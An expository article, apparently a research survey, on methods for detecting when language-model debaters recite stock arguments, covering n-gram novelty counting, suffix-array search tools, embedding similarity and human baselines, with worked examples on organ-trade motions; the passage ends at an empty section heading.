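# Detecting Stock-Case Recitation in Language-Model Debate Transcripts

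## What it means for a debater to recite a stock case

In a formal debate, one side defends a motion, a proposal such as "We should legalize the organ trade", and the other attacks it. Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019), in *Argument Invention from First Principles*, represent a motion as a topic paired with an action from a fixed list, such as "ban" or "legalize". Debaters may be people or language models, and formats vary. In the format IBM used for Project Debater, a system it built to argue against people, each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two minutes (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021, *An autonomous debating system*).

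A stock case is a set of arguments for one side of a motion that were already in circulation before the debate. A stock case for legalizing the organ trade might include the arguments that a legal market might shorten waiting lists and that people should control their own bodies. A debater recites when it reproduces known material, verbatim or paraphrased, instead of working out an argument for the debate at hand. This is normal practice among human debaters. Competitive debaters often have only minutes to prepare for a topic they know little about, with no books or internet, and Bilu and colleagues report that they fall back on a "bank" of arguments refined in past debates. A language model may have a much larger bank, since its training text can include a good part of what people have published about a motion.

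Researchers compared reasoning with reciting on tests with right answers before anyone applied the contrast to debate. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave language models unfamiliar variants of 11 tasks and found that their performance consistently dropped. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired simple problems with versions in which one condition had changed. In one problem, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive toward each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. On the 158 text pairs, models of early 2025 scored about 52 points out of 100 lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Those models are long out of date, but the design still shows why recitation is harder to detect in debate. A model that recites the usual solution to the car problem gets the altered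 one wrong, and the error reveals the recitation. A debate motion has no answer key, so a recited case for legalizing the organ trade is still a good reply to someone who asks why anyone would legalize it.

Whether a debater is reciting depends on how it produced an argument, but a transcript records only what it said. One debater might reason from the shortage of kidneys to a sentence about waiting lists, while another repeats the same sentence from its training text. Even complete access to that text would not show which had happened. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word overlaps between a model's output and its full training data, and warns users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output. Matching a transcript to training text can show that an argument was available beforehand, but establishing recitation also requires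 tests of how the model produced it. Researchers appear not to have published any set of model debates labelled for recitation, so much of the evidence about detection comes from human speeches, essays and general text.

### Why recitation matters

Stock-case recitation matters partly because people use debates to measure how well a model can argue. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues set the language model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates. Five raters picked the winner of each debate and scored it on 11 dimensions. If a model does well in such a test by reciting a memorized case, its score overstates how well it could construct a case on a motion nobody has argued before.

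Project Debater, whose engineers knew the source of every word it spoke, shows that a system can debate decently with mostly reused material. Across 78 motions, Slonim and colleagues traced 41.8% of its words to arguments mined from newspapers, 27.0% to a store of general arguments prepared in advance and 17.6% to canned text. Rebuttals made up most of the rest. Raters who did not know which speeches were the system's scored its opening speeches well above those of the other automatic systems and fairly close to those of human experts. On 50 of the 78 motions, the raters' average agreement that it had performed decently was at least 4 out of 5. Recitation inflates a score if the test is meant to measure the invention of arguments, but it may not if the test is meant to measure choosing and arranging existing material, which is also an ability and a hard one to build.

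*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) offers a more hopeful view of debate. It turns exam questions into debates in which one model defends the official answer and another defends an alternative, reasoning that an opponent penalizes superficial memorization. That is plausible for a memorized answer, since the opponent can ask for reasons, but less convincing for a stock case, because the debater has memorized the reasons. Stock replies exist as well. The online collection Debatabase lists responses to its arguments, and Project Debater used them for rebuttals when a motion matched.

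Recitation also matters for a proposal to use debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which system said the most true and useful things. Irving et al. hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, a person asks the two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

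Irving and colleagues stress that good debaters would not list every relevant consideration, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. They would follow one line of dispute until they reached a statement the judge can assess. The passport is decisive because it concerns this traveller and this trip. A stock case for Bali would mention the beaches but not the passport, and a judge who heard a stock case from each side would have only general descriptions of the two places to compare.

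The instructions in recent experiments leave debaters plenty of room to recite a stock case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters have three rounds, may not concede and are told that winning is the primary objective. The guidelines call for consistency, logic, persuasive rhetoric and answers to the opponent, and those in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) are nearly the same. A debater could meet most of these demands from memory. The likely exception is answering what the opponent has just said, though even there a stock reply will often be enough.

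A stock argument can still be sound, relevant and the best thing to say, so a recitation score can't replace a judgment of quality. If a legal market would save patients who now die waiting for a kidney, the judge should hear that, however many people have said it before. Bilu and colleagues go further and argue that effective rhetoric starts from what the audience already accepts, not from the most original premises. Some evidence also suggests that unfamiliar arguments are worse on average. *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020) compared short arguments from crowd workers with an expert's list of key points, which are one-sentence statements of arguments that many people make about a motion. Arguments that matched exactly one key point had an average quality score of 0.84, against 0.75 for arguments that matched none. One of the unmatched arguments opposed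 human cloning because the world already has too many people.

### Four degrees of reuse

Most methods break a transcript into argument units before measuring anything. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) defines an argument unit as a distinct substantive claim or reason made by the speaker, and extracts one to four from each turn. A unit can draw on known material in several ways, and a method that detects one may miss another.

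The plainest form of recitation is verbatim reuse, which repeats known wording. A paraphrase makes the same claim in different words. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, count paraphrase as reuse of training text because they hold that novelty should depend on content. Lai makes a similar point about repetition within a single debate, where a speaker can return to an earlier claim without copying its wording.

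New support is a looser kind of reuse, in which the debater makes a known key point but backs it with a reason, example or mechanism of its own. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates an essay's main argument from its sub-arguments, then compares essays on the same question that share a main argument. Among human writers, 41.0% of the sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% among language models given only the question. Writers who agree on the key point can therefore still support it in original ways.

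In transfer, a debater applies an all-purpose argument to a new motion. The standard example is the black-market argument, which holds that a ban drives a trade underground and makes it more dangerous. Bilu and colleagues, who catalogued such arguments, note that it suits motions as different as legalizing the organ trade and banning pornography, but suits legalizing polygamy much less well. The debater therefore has to judge, at least, whether the argument fits. *Reasoning or Reciting?* describes a similar mix of recall and reasoning in a hypothetical model that has memorized a logic puzzle about dogs. Given the same puzzle about headphones, the model swaps the dogs back in and solves the version it knows. *R-Debater* (2025) treats debating in general this way, as retrieving fragments of earlier arguments and adapting them to the current exchange. If that is right, much debating falls between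 pure recitation and building a case from scratch.

The following invented speech supports the motion "We should legalize the organ trade." It contains one sentence for each degree of reuse, followed by an argument that is not on any list.

> A legal market in organs would save the lives of patients who now die on the waiting list. I, not Parliament, should decide what happens to my kidney. Sellers would be safer too, because a clinic would have to pay a deposit and would get it back only if the seller passed a check-up five years later. Under a ban, the trade in kidneys continues, but it is run by criminals who answer to no one for what happens in the operating room. And once kidneys have a public price, a court will know how much to award a patient whose surgeon ruins one.

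The known arguments in the table are invented as well. Together they make up the small list against which the speech can be scored.

| Sentence | Known argument in the invented list | Degree of reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | A legal market in organs would save the lives of patients who now die on the waiting list. | Verbatim reuse |
| Own kidney | People have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies. | Paraphrase |
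| Clinic's deposit | Legal sales would be safer for the people who sell organs. | New support |
| Criminals | Banning a product creates a black market that is more dangerous than legal sale. | Transfer |
| Court award | None | None found |

These labels depend on which arguments the list includes. The invented list has the black-market argument only in its general form. If it included a version about organs, the sentence on criminals would count as a paraphrase. The court-award sentence is new only relative to this list, and a debater could have picked it up from a law journal. Its argument is also rather weak, since the price of a kidney is a poor measure of how losing one affects a patient.

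### What to compare a transcript with

The reference collection is the body of known text or arguments with which argument units are compared. A match is a decision, by a stated rule, that an argument unit and an item in the collection have the same content. The matcher is the program, model or person that makes this decision.

A curated list is the smallest kind of collection and the easiest to interpret. For the study by Bar-Haim and colleagues, a professional debater wrote up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics, 378 in all, without seeing the arguments that the list would have to cover. The researchers had first planned to use Debatabase's argument headlines as key points, but the headlines varied too much in specificity and covered too few of the crowd-sourced arguments. A match with a curated list shows that an argument is standard, but not that a model ever saw the list.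 If the list leaves out many standard arguments, debaters who use them will look original.

Debate archives record what people said or wrote for one side or the other. Kim and colleagues drew on 1,039 short essays from 195 debates hosted by the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from the *Boston Review*. A researcher can use an archive to learn how common an argument was and how people worded and supported it. Publication dates also help when compared with a model's training cutoff, which is the date of the latest text in its training data. An essay published after the cutoff cannot be the source of an argument the model memorized, though an older text with the same argument could be.

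News archives contain a wider range of arguments than debate archives. Project Debater searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims, meaning concise statements with a clear stance on the motion, so it could find arguments that nobody had listed. But the results are noisy. For a motion on artificial insemination, the system brought in arguments about livestock, and Slonim and colleagues count mistaking which side an argument supports among its most common local errors. This method will also find few claims for motions that newspapers seldom discuss.

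Only a model's full training text can show what it was exposed to. For one of the models that OLMoTrace covers, that text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Liu and colleagues can search it because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its models' training data. Many developers keep theirs private, so a researcher studying one of their models has to search a substitute, such as a public collection of web text. Not finding an argument there is weak evidence that the model's training text didn't contain it.

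### Why a human baseline is needed

If four of the five argument units in a model's speech match a curated list, that match rate means little without a human baseline, which is the score that people's own arguments on comparable motions get from the same measure. People who write a sentence or two about a familiar motion mostly say familiar things, whether they remember them or think of them afresh. In the study by Bar-Haim and colleagues, the expert's key points covered 72.5% of the crowd's arguments, annotators agreed that no key point fitted only 4.7%, and they disagreed about the rest.

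A human baseline can reveal a difference that the model's score alone would not show. When Kim and colleagues gave five language models only the debate question, 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique among the models' answers to that question. The equivalent figure for human writers on the same *New York Times* debates was 65.3%. The topics alone can't explain the models' narrow range, since people made a much wider range of arguments about them.

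A baseline also corrects for the effects of a passage's length and subject on its similarity score. Without one, the same score can mean different things for a short speech and a long essay. Davydov and colleagues divide a model's similarity to its training text by the median similarity of comparable human writing from outside that text. A result of 1 means that the model's output is about as close to the training text as the human writing is, and a higher result means that it is closer. Models in the small SmolLM family scored about 1 when they continued documents that people had begun.

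The choice of human comparison group matters as much as the calculation. Crowd workers who write single sentences are a poor comparison for a model that delivers whole speeches, and experienced debaters bring prepared arguments of their own. A model that matches known arguments as often as a champion debater may still be reciting most of its case, because the champion may be too.

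## Counting word sequences shared with known text

Verbatim reuse is the easiest form of recitation to detect, because a program can find repeated wording without interpreting the argument. The standard method counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. If a speech shares long runs of words with an essay in a debate archive, the debater probably did not arrive at that wording independently. A lack of shared runs does not show that a speech is original, since a debater can reword an entire stock case and share hardly any long runs with it. The main n-gram studies cover encyclopedia articles, web pages, essays and reviews, not debates between models.

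### The procedure

A program first normalizes the speech and the reference collection in the same way, usually by converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation. It then splits the speech into words or tokens, lists every n-gram and looks each one up in an index of the collection. A speech of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams. The share that the program does not find is the speech's n-gram novelty:

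n-gram novelty = (n-grams not found in the collection) ÷ (L − n + 1)

The invented list of arguments about the organ trade includes "A legal market in organs would save the lives of patients who now die on the waiting list." The 12-word sentence "A regulated market would save the lives of patients who need kidneys" shares seven consecutive words with it, from "would" to "who". With n set to 5, the 12-word sentence has 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 five-grams, and the shared run contains 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 of them: "would save the lives of", "save the lives of patients" and "the lives of patients who". The other five are not in the list, so the sentence's five-gram novelty is 5/8, or 62.5%.

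The result depends heavily on n. The same sentence is 25% novel if the program looks up single words, 50% novel for three-word runs, 83% for seven-word runs and 100% for eight-word runs. It is therefore better to plot novelty against n than to pick one value, and to also report the longest shared run, which is seven words here.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) uses a measure that gives both the longest shared run and the n-gram novelty. For each word, the program records the length of the longest run of words that ends there and also occurs in the collection. For the example sentence, the values are 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 0 and 0. The maximum, 7, is the length of the longest shared run, and the mean, 2.5, summarizes the whole sentence. Three of the values are 5 or more, one for each five-gram found in the collection,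 and the same kind of count gives the novelty for any n.

Other researchers count characters. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, report the share of a text's characters that lie in matches of at least 50 characters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, take the 50-character string starting at each word and calculate the share of these strings that occurs in the collection. They used this to check whether test questions had leaked onto the web, and called a question clean if the share was below 20% and dirty if it was 80% or more. The seven-word run in the example is 36 characters long, so by either measure the sentence would have no overlap with the list.

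Normalization matters because exact searches may miss text with minor differences, as Xu and colleagues warn about their own case-sensitive search. Transcripts of spoken debates also contain errors. If a transcriber mishears the middle word of a nine-word quotation, only two runs of four words still match, and a search for five-grams finds nothing.

### Searching trillions of words

A simple program can compare a speech with a few hundred key points. Comparing it with a model's training text is harder, because a table of every n-gram would be too large to store. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate that a five-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and longer n-grams would need far more. Their search engine, infini-gram, uses a suffix array instead.

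A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". A suffix array stores the starting positions of all the suffixes in this order, so suffixes that begin with the same string are next to each other. In "banana", two neighbouring suffixes start with "an", so "an" occurs twice. To count a phrase, a program finds the first and last suffixes that start with it by repeatedly halving the range it searches. About 40 halvings are enough for a trillion positions. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens at 7 bytes per token. On one of their collections, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, their program infini-gram counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

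Merrill and colleagues' tool, Rusty-DAWG, represents the collection as a network of states. The program reads the speech one token at a time, follows a link for each token and keeps track of the longest current match. When no link fits, it falls back to a shorter match. Search time depends on the length of the speech but not on the size of the collection. The network needs about four times as much storage as a suffix array.

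OLMoTrace, the tool by Liu and colleagues that searches a model's full training data, extends infini-gram to find the longest shared runs directly. For each token of the output, it searches for the text from that token to the end. The training data almost never contains all of that text, so the search ends between two neighbouring entries in the alphabetical list. One of those entries must begin with the longest match, so one search per token is enough. The program then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. The process took about 4.5 seconds for responses that averaged 458 tokens.

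More recent tools need less storage or allow looser matches. Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to index 46 terabytes of text, including three web crawls from early 2025, in a compressed form 44% the size of the original. Retrieval is slower, taking up to 4.5 seconds for a 3,000-character document, but fast enough for checking a few speeches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that keeps word order but accepts words of similar meaning, so "save the lives of patients" might also match "save the lives of sufferers". It can search a trillion tokens for a phrase of about ten tokens in less than a second. This would catch light rewording, but not an argument put in entirely different words.

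### Comparisons with human writing

The two best-known studies of n-gram novelty in model text reached opposite conclusions. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) found that model text was less novel than human text in short word sequences and more novel in long ones. Merrill and colleagues (2024) found the reverse. Both studies used long-outdated models, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the reasons they disagreed still matter to anyone designing such a comparison.

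| | McCoy and colleagues | Merrill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three small models and GPT-2 | Pythia, up to 12 billion parameters |
| Training text | 103 million words of Wikipedia; for GPT-2, 7.7 billion words of web pages | 334 billion tokens of web text, books, code and email |
| Human baseline | Held-out text from the same source as the training text | Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the training text was collected |
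| New two-word runs | Models 2–3%, people 6% (Wikipedia) | Model 8%, people 5% |
| Longer runs | Models more novel above six words | Model less novel above four tokens; at ten tokens, model 93%, people 98% |

Differences in baseline probably explain much of the disagreement about long runs. Merrill and colleagues also tried a baseline of held-out text from the same source as their training text, as McCoy and colleagues had done. A quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% appeared there in full. These duplicates inflated the baseline's overlap with the training text, and Pythia's output was more novel than the baseline at every length. Duplication may also have affected McCoy and colleagues' study, since its Wikipedia articles included 159 on different years of the same rowing race, many sharing sentences.

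Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and training text may explain the difference for short runs. How the models chose their words may also have contributed. McCoy and colleagues let a model choose only among the 40 words it rated most probable at each point, whereas Pythia could normally choose any token. Narrowing the choice favours familiar combinations. When Merrill and colleagues had Pythia always take the most probable token, the share of ten-token runs that were new fell from 93% to 69%. A sampling setting can therefore make two transcripts from the same model differ in novelty, so a study of debate should hold the setting fixed or at least report it.

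A study of debate would also have to check that the human speeches are not in the reference collection. If the collection includes a website with a champion's speech, that speech will match its own copy, and the champion will appear to recite everything. The safest baseline is speeches given after the collection was complete.

Averages can hide the most serious copying. McCoy and colleagues found that models rarely repeated more than ten words in a row, yet GPT-2 several times reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. One such passage in a debate would be stronger evidence of copying than a small change in average novelty, which is another reason to report the longest shared run. High novelty also doesn't show that an argument is good. Random nonsense would score close to 100%, and expert readers often find nothing original in text with high n-gram novelty.

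### Why a missing match is weak evidence

Any matching rule needs a minimum length. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters, while Llama 3's looked for shared runs of eight tokens. An experiment in the same paper shows why a debate passage with no match under either rule can't safely be assumed to be absent from the model's training text, or to be the debater's own composition.

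The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then collected 50-token passages that a model had memorized, meaning it produced the last 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared a run of five or more tokens with a memorized passage, the figure dropped to about 1%.

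The new models had not reinvented the passages, because Liu and colleagues checked a random sample and found near-copies of every one in the training text. They counted a passage as a near-copy if it was within 20 insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. The passages that models could still reproduce after the strictest deletion tended to be predictable, such as a list that counts upward in Roman numerals. The researchers also fine-tuned models on garbled versions of a news article. The models could then reproduce the article exactly, even though no garbled version shared an n-gram of the specified length with it.

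A passage can therefore have no match under the 50-character rule or the eight-token rule and still come from the training text. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because short runs often match by chance or because they are idioms. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single value of n works well. A researcher who finds no match for a suspicious passage can at least repeat Liu and colleagues' search for near-copies, although this takes a lot of computation in a large collection.

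A long exact match is much more informative. In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, a set of slides on the experiment, Liu (2025) still treats a word-for-word completion as strong evidence that the text, or something very close to it, was in the training data. The passages that the model could still complete after they were deleted from the training data support this, since nearly all of them either had a near-copy there or followed an obvious pattern. A paragraph about kidney sales doesn't follow an obvious pattern, so a debater that reproduces one exactly was almost certainly trained on that paragraph or a close variant.

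However, stock arguments may not be what models most often memorize word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment with another model and found that many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate. Merrill and colleagues likewise found many licences among the long runs that Pythia repeated. Such texts recur thousands of times in identical form. The waiting-list argument for organ sales also recurs, but writers word it differently each time, so a model could learn the argument well without memorizing any one version.

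A search for exact runs can miss text that has been only lightly reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name had split a long match into short pieces that also appeared in many unrelated programs.

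Writers can reword prose more freely than code. "Patients would stop dying while they wait for a transplant" makes the waiting-list argument but shares no two consecutive words with the listed version, so its novelty is 100% for every n above 1. Debaters seldom state a known claim in its listed words, so most recited arguments will probably look like this one.

### Quoted evidence and reused arguments

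The written evidence that competitive debaters in the United States keep shows why shared wording and shared arguments need separate treatment. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) collects more than 3.5 million documents that high school and college teams had posted online. Each document is a "card", a passage from an article, book or report that a debater has prepared for a speech. Each card's record has separate fields for the full text, the words the debater reads aloud and the "tag", the debater's own short statement of the argument.

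The records also include a duplicate count. A sample card tagged "Biodiversity loss causes human extinction" has a count of 122. Of the 4,830,561 rows, 1,639,292 have a count of 1, which presumably means the search found no second copy. To produce the counts, Roush and colleagues split each card into sentences, removed everything except letters, lowercased the text and discarded short sentences. They treated cards as duplicates if they shared enough sentences at similar positions.

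The count therefore measures how often debaters reused a quotation, and it can badly understate how often they made the argument. If ten teams argue that biodiversity loss will lead to human extinction and each quotes a different article, every card can have a count of 1. The count can also overstate how common an argument is. A debater could quote a much-used article on the price of kidneys to support the unusual argument that courts could use that price to set compensation. The quotation would match many cards, even though possibly no other debater had used it to make that argument.

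The program should separate a transcript's quoted words from the debater's own sentences before scoring it. It can then compare the quoted words with the full text of known sources, and the debater's sentences with the tags. Roush and colleagues explain that debaters often write the tag first and then look for evidence to fit it, so the tag is usually the better record of the argument. A match between the quoted words and a card shows only that the debater used a known document. Evidence of a stock case has to come from matching arguments, and tags are so short that their exact wording will rarely match.

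Even quotations are hard to match, because debaters skip words when they read. The full text of the biodiversity card begins "As the sixth mass extinction event accelerates around the world", while the spoken version begins "As the sixth mass extinction accelerates humans". Skipping "event" reduces the first shared run to five words, which an eight-word rule would miss. A search of the field that contains the spoken words would find the whole passage, but only if the new debater had skipped the same words.

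The collection also covers only American school and college topics from 2014 to 2022, and about two thirds of the evidence comes from policy debate, a format in which the quality and quantity of evidence count for more than delivery. A speech on another motion may have few matches simply because no team had to prepare for that motion.

### Stock phrases and the opponent's words

Many shared word sequences have nothing to do with the argument. The phrase "for all of these reasons, I urge you to support the motion" will match text in almost any debate archive. Length is a poor guide to which matches matter, because Aerni and colleagues found that their 50-character matches included both rare memorized strings and very common phrases.

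OLMoTrace ranks shared runs by rarity. It multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens in a run and ranks the runs with the smallest products first. For example, if each of five tokens makes up 1% of all text, the product is one in 10 billion. If two of them are instead as rare as one in 100,000, the product is a million times smaller. When Liu and colleagues ranked runs by length instead, the documents they retrieved were less relevant to the output.

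The rarity ranking helps a person decide what to read, but it does not give a recitation score. OLMoTrace keeps one run for every 20 tokens of output, so a long response will have more highlighted runs than a short one even if it copies less. The documents behind the highlights can also be only loosely related to the response. A language model judge rated the first document for each response an average of 1.82 for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 3.

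A researcher could instead discard any run that also appears in speeches on unrelated motions. This would remove greetings and closing formulas, but it would also remove the wording of all-purpose arguments, such as the black-market argument, and so hide cases of transfer.

The motion itself is another source of empty matches. "We should legalize the organ trade" has six words and so contains two five-grams, and any speaker who repeats it will match every earlier debate on the motion. Rebuttals pose a similar problem. If the first speaker recites a paragraph from a well-known essay and the second quotes a sentence of it to answer it, a search will find that sentence in the collection and count it against the second speaker.

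Earlier studies differ on how to treat text that the model repeats from its context. McCoy and colleagues count a run as copied if it appears in either the training text or what the model has already read or written, though they report that leaving out the context changes their results little. Aerni and colleagues reduce the length of each match by the length of the longest string it shares with the prompt. Their approach suits debate better, with the prompt taken to include the motion, the instructions and all of the opponent's turns. Researchers can still report repetition within the debate as a separate figure.

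### When the training text is private

Aerni and colleagues studied models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The training data was private, so they instead searched 10 terabytes of public web text that extended to March 2022. They describe the result as a lower bound on reproduction, because the models had probably also learned from newer pages and private sources. But the result could also be too high, since some of the pages they searched may not have been in any model's training data.

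Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the output was in passages of 50 characters or more that matched web text. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The researchers also asked the models for news articles about events from before and after each model's training cutoff. The overlap with web text was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that much of it came from memory and not just from the conventions of news writing.

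The human baseline for argumentative writing consisted of film reviews, which are fairly different from debate speeches. The median human review had no match of 50 characters, but the mean was above 7% because a few reviewers had plagiarized at length. The mean alone would therefore have overstated how much a typical reviewer borrows. Human debate speeches could produce the same distortion if a few speakers read long passages of evidence, so a baseline for debate should include the median and the full range of scores as well as the mean.

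## Comparing meaning with text embeddings

Text embeddings can match two versions of an argument that share hardly any wording, which n-gram counts can't do. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and an embedding model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings are good for finding known arguments that a speech might be repeating, but they are much less reliable for deciding whether two passages make the same argument, because passages on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other.

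### From sentences to a score

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If u is (3, 4) and v is (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

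To score a speech, a model first extracts its argument units. An embedding model then converts each unit and each item in the reference collection into an embedding, and a program finds the item nearest to each unit. For a unit a and a collection C, the unit's score is the highest cosine:

r(a) = max cos(embedding of a, embedding of d), over all items d in C

The score of a speech with n units is the average of these maxima:

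score = (r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(aₙ)) ÷ n

Suppose a speech has three units with maxima of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.49. Its score is their average, 0.74. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.8, two units match. Reporting both figures is useful because three units that each scored 0.74 would give the same average with no matches.

No threshold suits every embedding model, so it also makes sense to try several. *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments* (2020) compared sentences from an online forum with statements on Kialo, a website where users post arguments for and against a claim, and counted how many statements matched each sentence at four different thresholds.

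### Extracting argument units

A speech usually contains several arguments, and a single embedding of the whole speech would blend them. Lai, who studied repetition in debates between models, therefore had the language model Llama 4 Scout divide each turn into argument units. The model received the motion, the speaker's side and the text of the turn. For each unit it returned a claim, a warrant (the reason the claim is supposed to hold), any evidence or example, and a label for the type of argument. Only two of its 7,456 outputs were unreadable.

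Human annotators rated the overall quality of a sample of the extractions at 3.98 out of 5 for English and 3.92 for Chinese. The extractor captured every major argument in 98.8% of the English turns and 95.9% of the Chinese ones. It invented an argument in 2% of the English turns and none of the Chinese ones.

Lai also repeated the extraction for 30 of the motions with DeepSeek-Chat instead of Llama 4 Scout. In English, DeepSeek-Chat's claims were about a third longer, and it left the warrant empty for 1% of units, compared with 33% for Llama 4 Scout. The difference in repetition between the Chinese and English debates was nearly the same, at 0.051 with DeepSeek-Chat and 0.047 with Llama 4 Scout. A comparison between two groups of speeches can therefore give similar results with quite different extractors, provided that the same extractor processes both groups.

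The choice of fields to embed matters more for detecting recitation. Lai's main analysis uses only the claim. In the invented speech on the organ trade, the claim that legal sales would be safer for sellers is stock, and only the clinic's deposit is new. A program that embeds only the claim will treat the whole unit as stock. Embedding the warrant too should lower the unit's similarity to stock arguments, because the warrant includes the deposit.

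A researcher could calculate both scores and look for units whose similarity drops when the warrant is added. Part of any drop will come from comparing a longer text with a short list item, so the researcher would also have to measure how much the similarity drops for human arguments.

### Calibrating with human writing

Davydov and colleagues define the novelty of a text as 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any document in the training text. Their method has three stages, the last of which is division by a human baseline.

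Davydov and colleagues cut the training text into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens, embedded every chunk and retrieved the 100 nearest to each text they wanted to test. They rescored these candidates with ColBERTv2, a slower model that compares two texts token by token instead of reducing each to a single list of numbers. They applied it to pieces of the tested text, from 50 to 500 tokens long, and kept each piece's highest score. They then divided that score by the median for human-written pieces of the same length, so a score of 0.72 against a human median of 0.60 gives a calibrated similarity of 1.2.

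In more than 700 cases, the slower model moved the fast search's second-ranked chunk into first place. It rarely promoted a chunk from the bottom ten of the 100, so retrieving more would have made little difference. The fast search also ranked a chunk higher if the relevant passage came early in it, so an argument near the end of a long essay is easier to miss. This is a reason to split the reference collection into argument units as well.

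Davydov and colleagues tested two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, whose training text is public. They tested the 360-million and 1.7-billion-parameter versions, both before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). In one experiment, the models either continued 1,210 human documents, mostly posts and scientific papers, from their first 1,000 tokens, or wrote without a prompt. The unprompted text was closer to the training text than the continuations were, especially in short pieces. SmolLM2's continuations were slightly closer to the training text than human writing was, but SmolLM's were not.

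Other experiments used school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and rewriting tasks. For these, Davydov and colleagues kept only the responses that passed a test of correctness or quality, because nonsense is unlike the training text and would look novel. The instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models gave more novel responses than the untuned ones on all three tasks. Mathematics answers were the closest to the training text, probably because there are few ways to write a correct solution.

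With debates, a person would have to remove the incoherent speeches. Davydov and colleagues checked 50 unprompted texts from each SmolLM2 model. They removed up to eight incoherent texts per model, and the overall trends stayed the same.

Scores for individual texts look much less dependable. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger SmolLM2 model said it isn't harmful, and its answer had a calibrated similarity of 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned of a blockage and scored 0.51. This difference makes some sense because a short, general sentence probably has many near-copies in the training text. But the same two models also solved a problem about two cars in almost identical words, and their solutions scored 1.31 and 0.73, on opposite sides of the human median. One calibrated score therefore can't show that a debater recited an argument. Davydov and colleagues call their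 scores relative measures of whole distributions and warn against using them to identify memorized content.

Their comparison with human judgment was small. One person read 149 pairs of correct answers to the questions about misconceptions and chose the more novel or creative answer in each pair, without knowing which model had written it. The choice agreed with the score in 83% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But every pair contained one answer from an instruction-tuned model and one from its untuned version, and the tuned model's answers are longer and more detailed in the published examples. A person who preferred detail might have agreed with the score nearly as often. The test also provides little evidence about whether the score can separate two arguments by the same debater.

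The choice of human baseline also affects the results. Davydov and colleagues recalculated the scores for the misconception questions with a different set of approved human answers. All the values changed scale, and the two instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models swapped places in the ranking, but the tuned models were still more novel than the untuned ones. For debate, large differences that persist across several groups of human speakers would be safer to rely on.

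### Repetition within debates between models

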